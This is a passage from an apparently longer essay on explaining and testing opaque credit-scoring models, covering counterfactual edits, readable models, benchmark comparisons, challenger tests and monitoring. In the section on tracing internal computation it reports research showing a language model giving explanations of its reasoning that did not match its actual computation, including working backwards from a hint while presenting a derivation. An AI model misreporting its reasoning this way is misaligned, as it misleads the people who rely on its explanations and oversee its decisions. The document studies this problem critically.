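An applicant's letter, unlike a form, has no fixed set of inputs to change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the size of an edit by how much of the text it altered and how far it changed the meaning. These measures can differ greatly. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses the meaning, while rewriting the letter in formal English changes many words but no facts. Style can also affect the decision, since Arcuschin and colleagues found two models that approved formal applications three to four points more often. No program can try every possible letter, so the "smallest" change can only be the smallest one found. A lender could search for changes to the facts while keeping the style fixed, and test the effect of style separately.

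The same letter may also get different answers on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the model's explanation can vary too, and that removing a comma can unexpectedly change the output. A counterfactual then has to compare how often each version of the letter gets a given answer. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 after they gave the code's parameters neutral names. A lender could report that its model approved the original letter in six of 30 runs and the altered one in 28.

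This matters most for cases near the boundary between the two answers. Mayne and colleagues found that one model's predictions stayed the same over 50 rewordings of the question, except in a narrow band around that boundary. The smallest change that flips the prediction falls in that band, which is another reason to recommend a somewhat larger one.

A surrogate needs measurable features, which somebody must first extract from the text or vary deliberately. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes a choice experiment on immigration decisions, in which researchers varied the attributes of applicants and estimated how much each one affected the choice. The language models wrote that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favored women. Such a surrogate can reveal only the influence of the attributes included in it, so one based on income, debt and time in the job would miss an effect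 of writing style.

The surrogate should also predict how often the model approves an applicant, rather than a single outcome. If the model approves an applicant in 70% of runs, a surrogate that always predicts the same outcome for that applicant can match at most 70% of the runs.

A reviewer can compare the facts in the model's explanation with the applicant's letter and documents. If debt is half of income in the explanation but a quarter in the loan statement, the reviewer has found an error. The reviewer must then rerun the case to see whether the error affected the decision. The lender should keep the exact input, the model version, the working notes and the answer, because a later run may not reproduce the refusal.

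### Tracing the computation inside the model

Tests that change the input cannot fully show where an explanation comes from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass all of them even if its explanation never drew on the internal cause of its decision. Checking whether it did requires evidence from inside the model.

Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map how patterns of activity inside a model contribute to one output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly used a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another case, the model was given a trigonometry question with a hint that the answer was 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint while writing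 what looked like a derivation. These traces are good evidence that a self-explanation can be wrong, but they concern short calculations, and a decision based on several pages of prose would be much harder to trace.

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them by asking an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into the model. The study did not test methods that alter the internal activity,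 so it does not rule out tracing a decision that way. For now, a lender that wants to know whether religion affected a refusal will learn more by changing the religion and running the application again than by reading these descriptions.

There is no clear sign that any regulator accepts an internal trace as an explanation of a decision, though the evidence is thin and dates from 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention "mechanistic" techniques only in a footnote, as one of four categories of methods for explaining generative AI. They also cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which observed in 2024 that established methods for explaining such systems' outputs were generally lacking.

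In C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" that is also concise and intelligible. A trace might seem to meet the first requirement, since it comes from the computation itself. To meet the second, a lender would have to reduce a map of internal activity to a few sentences, and then show that those sentences were still faithful to the model.

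## Using a simpler model, or testing and limiting the opaque one

A lender that cannot explain its model faithfully can instead replace it with one that people can read, or keep it and justify its use with tests and limits.

### Models that people can read

The usual readable model in lending is the scorecard, which adds or deducts points for each fact about an applicant. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, became the industry's default method by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending. Boosted trees dominated the ECB's workshops, but those were specifically about AI. Small decision trees and short lists of if-then rules are also readable.

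An additive model has a separate curve for each input, and the score is the sum of the values on those curves. One popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds the curves out of small trees. As *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* describes, the program fits a small tree to one input, uses the next input to reduce the remaining error, and cycles through all the inputs many times. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs.

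An additive model with separate curves for income, debt and time in the job could not reproduce the loan model's fifteen-point deduction, which depends on income and time in the job together. Adding a joint term for those two inputs would let it match the formula exactly. A chart of that term would show the deduction to anyone at the lender.

### The case for replacing the opaque model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong for some inputs. A readable model avoids this problem because the formula people read is the one that produces the decision.

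Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as incomes and debts. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. The researchers gained more by interpreting the results than by switching algorithms, because interpretation helped them correct the data and some false assumptions. Their most accurate models used only a few meaningful inputs.

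Rudin also compares COMPAS, the secret system for predicting reoffending, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the data from Broward County, it made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS did. The program that found the list minimises

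share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of cases to be included. The fifteen-point deduction would therefore stay in the model only if it corrected at least ten more decisions in every thousand than it turned from right to wrong.

A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error.

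The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against boosted trees than it looks because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that there is no obvious way to make money from a model with three rules.

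### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. But some readable models are more flexible than the traditional scorecard, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites 2023 tests in which one of them, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), performed about as well as boosted trees such as XGBoost.

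*TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark that now covers 51 datasets from many fields. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces TabArena's leaderboard from October 2026, which includes tabular foundation models. These neural networks are trained in advance on many tables, and they take the past cases in a new table as part of their input.

| Method | Can people read it? | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
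|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a tabular foundation model | No | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | No | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 21.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 34.6% |

A method's gap is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than its own. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark measures error as 1 minus AUC, so a method with an AUC of 0.80 has a gap of 20% if the best method reaches 0.84.

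An EBM scores about three points worse than tuned boosted trees on this scale, and only about two points worse on the 38 datasets where the task is to pick a category, as in a loan decision. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the models that banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used. It holds up less well for foundation models, which clearly outperform both EBMs and boosted trees. The gap for XGBoost, in a version that combines several tuned models, grew from 9.1% in the 2025 paper to 17.8% in October 2026, probably because it was compared with newer, better models.

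On some datasets, though, a readable model performs almost as well as an opaque one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for both an EBM and XGBoost, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

A lender cannot easily predict which readable method will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) had a slight advantage, but the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and dataset characteristics such as size and class balance did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

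Other researchers have made opaque models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) alters TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights that staff can inspect. The altered model's accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the original's. A refused loan applicant could learn which past borrowers most influenced the prediction, but a neural network would still determine which borrowers counted as similar.

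A lender can also keep its boosted trees and rule out patterns that make no sense. With a monotonicity constraint on income, a higher income cannot lower the score if everything else stays the same. The constraint would have prevented the drop in the refused applicant's score just above an income of 45.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints reduce predictive performance on five public datasets, using three boosting programs. AUC fell by an average of 0.1% on loans from Lending Club, 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit, 0.3% on German credit data and 1.1% on Taiwanese credit cards. The loss was largest for Polish company bankruptcies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs. AUC fell by 2.4% on that dataset, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%. The loss for Lending Club was small partly because Koklev constrained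 only three of the eight inputs. A constrained ensemble is still too complex to read, but applicants can at least rely on the relationships that the lender has constrained.

### The challenger test

In a challenger test, the developer builds a readable model and shows how much better the opaque one performs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest using this test to make firms justify complexity. Rudin proposes two possible legal duties. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

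Developers could make the opaque model look better by comparing it with a weak readable model. It might perform much better than a plain scorecard but only slightly better than an explainable boosting machine (EBM). No readable method is reliably best, so a fair test needs several, each tuned as much as the opaque model.

The result also depends on how the lender measures performance. If the loan formula without the deduction approves 40 people whom the opaque model refuses, and 30 of them would repay, the formula is more accurate. But if each repaid loan earns 1,000 euros and each default costs 5,000, approving all 40 would earn 30,000 euros and lose 50,000. The opaque model is then more profitable, even though it refuses 30 people who would have repaid.

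The lender has no repayment records for those 40 people. To get some, it could lend to a random sample of such applicants and accept some losses. If it tests only on past borrowers, it will learn little about the applicants on whom the models disagree.

Nobody has settled how large a gain in performance justifies choosing an opaque model over a readable one. A difference of 0.001 in AUC, as in the cardiovascular data, would hardly be enough. *Stop comparing spells*, a paper on reasoning in medicine, describes a harder hypothetical case of predicting cardiac arrest in intensive care. A readable model with five measurements catches 75% of cases, while an opaque one with hundreds of inputs catches 85%. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in readable models. That is a good reason to insist on comparing the opaque model with a well-developed readable one, but it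 doesn't settle what a hospital should do if the readable model still misses more patients.

### When readable models are hard to read

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that rule lists, trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models. Every part of an EBM with 40 curves and 20 charts of paired inputs is visible, but few loan officers could use it to calculate a score. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) addresses this problem by using boosting to produce point scores that a person can add up by hand, and reports little loss of performance in many cases.

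Even a small decision tree can mislead someone who reads it correctly. Suppose a tree first tests whether income is above 45 and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with a debt above 8. A refused applicant with a lower income follows the path "income not above 45, debt above 8", yet income made no difference. A clerk who copied the path into a letter would give one real reason and one irrelevant one. *No silver bullet* shows that such redundancy can be arbitrarily large, and concludes that readable models need computed explanations too. For trees and rule lists, a program can find these explanations quickly.

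Leonelli objects that many organisations no longer have Rudin's choice, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would divide the work. In a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency, and a Bayesian network would then do the reasoning. The network is a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with a probability attached to each link, so the claimant could dispute a particular link.

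Leonelli proposes an untested design and says its most uncertain part is the translation from prose to the network's variables. The network could flag facts that contradict each other, but if the language model misread an income as a different plausible figure, the network's inferences might be valid but based on the wrong number.

### Testing and limiting an opaque model

A lender that keeps its opaque model can test it without being able to read it. In a repeatability test, staff run the same application through the model several times and check that the result stays the same. Boosted trees pass easily, but a language model may not.

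A stability test changes something that should matter little and measures how much the results change. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* applies this kind of test to rules for assessing children with torso injuries. The researchers varied their own modelling choices, such as whether to use a coma score as a number or split it at a threshold, and many of these choices made very little difference. A lender could raise every test applicant's income by one thousand euros and look for scores that fall. The lender would find the fifteen-point deduction only if the sample included recently hired applicants earning about 45,000 euros.

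Measuring error rates separately for different groups can reveal faults that the overall rate hides. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 people, an error rate of 10%. If 20 of those errors are among 50 recently hired people with high incomes, the rate is 40% in that group and about 8% among everyone else. The lender has to think of this group before it can check the group's error rate. With only 50 people, the group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

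Monitoring a model in use means comparing its inputs, its outputs and eventually the repayments with the test results. A circuit breaker stops the model when one of these measures leaves a set range. For example, a lender that normally approves half of its applicants could send every case to staff if approvals fell below 40% in a week. This would catch a faulty data feed that multiplied everyone's debt by ten, but not the deduction, because the normal approval rate has included its effect from the start.

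Limits on exposure restrict the damage from errors that go unnoticed. A bank might use the model only for loans below 5,000 euros, or only for one type of borrower. For models that calculate required capital, supervisors can also set an output floor, a minimum that applies whenever the model's result is lower.

The Basel III rules base capital on risk-weighted assets, which are loans and other assets adjusted for their riskiness. Once the rules are fully phased in, the floor for the figure from a bank's own model is 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the standard calculation gives 100 million euros and the bank's model gives 60 million, the bank must use 72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex models. A floor of 85%, for instance, would raise the figure to 85 million. The floor protects the bank's creditors if the model underestimates risk, but it doesn't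 help a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers argue that a reliable model needs no explanation. As Huang and Grote describe the argument, if the test sample is large enough and future cases come from the same population, the error rate in testing is a good estimate of the error rate in use. This estimate relies only on the model's track record, so it holds whether or not anyone can follow the calculations. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a related moral argument from Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

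The assumption about future cases often fails. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* recounts a 2018 study of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model performed very well at first, but its performance collapsed at other sites. It had learned to recognise images from a machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk.

Rudin thinks that a readable model, or even an explanation of the opaque one, would have revealed the problem in the X-ray case. Testing at other sites did reveal it. Huang and Grote report a view that explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that better data preparation and methods for detecting unfamiliar cases are more efficient. On that view, the X-ray case is a stronger argument for broader testing than for explanation. But a lender with only one market has no second site to test, and may not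 discover a similar fault until the economy changes.

A model can also be reliable at predicting the wrong thing. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which may be a poor measure of how much care people need. A model trained to predict costs could pass every accuracy test while underestimating the needs of patients who had received little care, because the tests would compare its predictions with recorded costs. To find this error, somebody has to question the choice of target, and a readable model does not guarantee that anyone will do so either.

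The strongest objection draws on Huang and Grote's distinction between the justification for using a model at all, which its developers and users owe to everyone, and a challenge to one decision, where the affected person has to find the error. A good track record can justify using the model, but it gives a refused applicant nothing to examine, and that applicant may be one of the people the model gets wrong.

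How much a readable model would help depends on the error. If the lender recorded the wrong debt, an applicant with the formula could work out the correct score, but the lender could also get that score from an opaque model by entering the right figure. If an applicant loses fifteen points because of a high income and a new job, the data may be correct. The applicant then needs to dispute the rule, which is possible only if somebody has found it.
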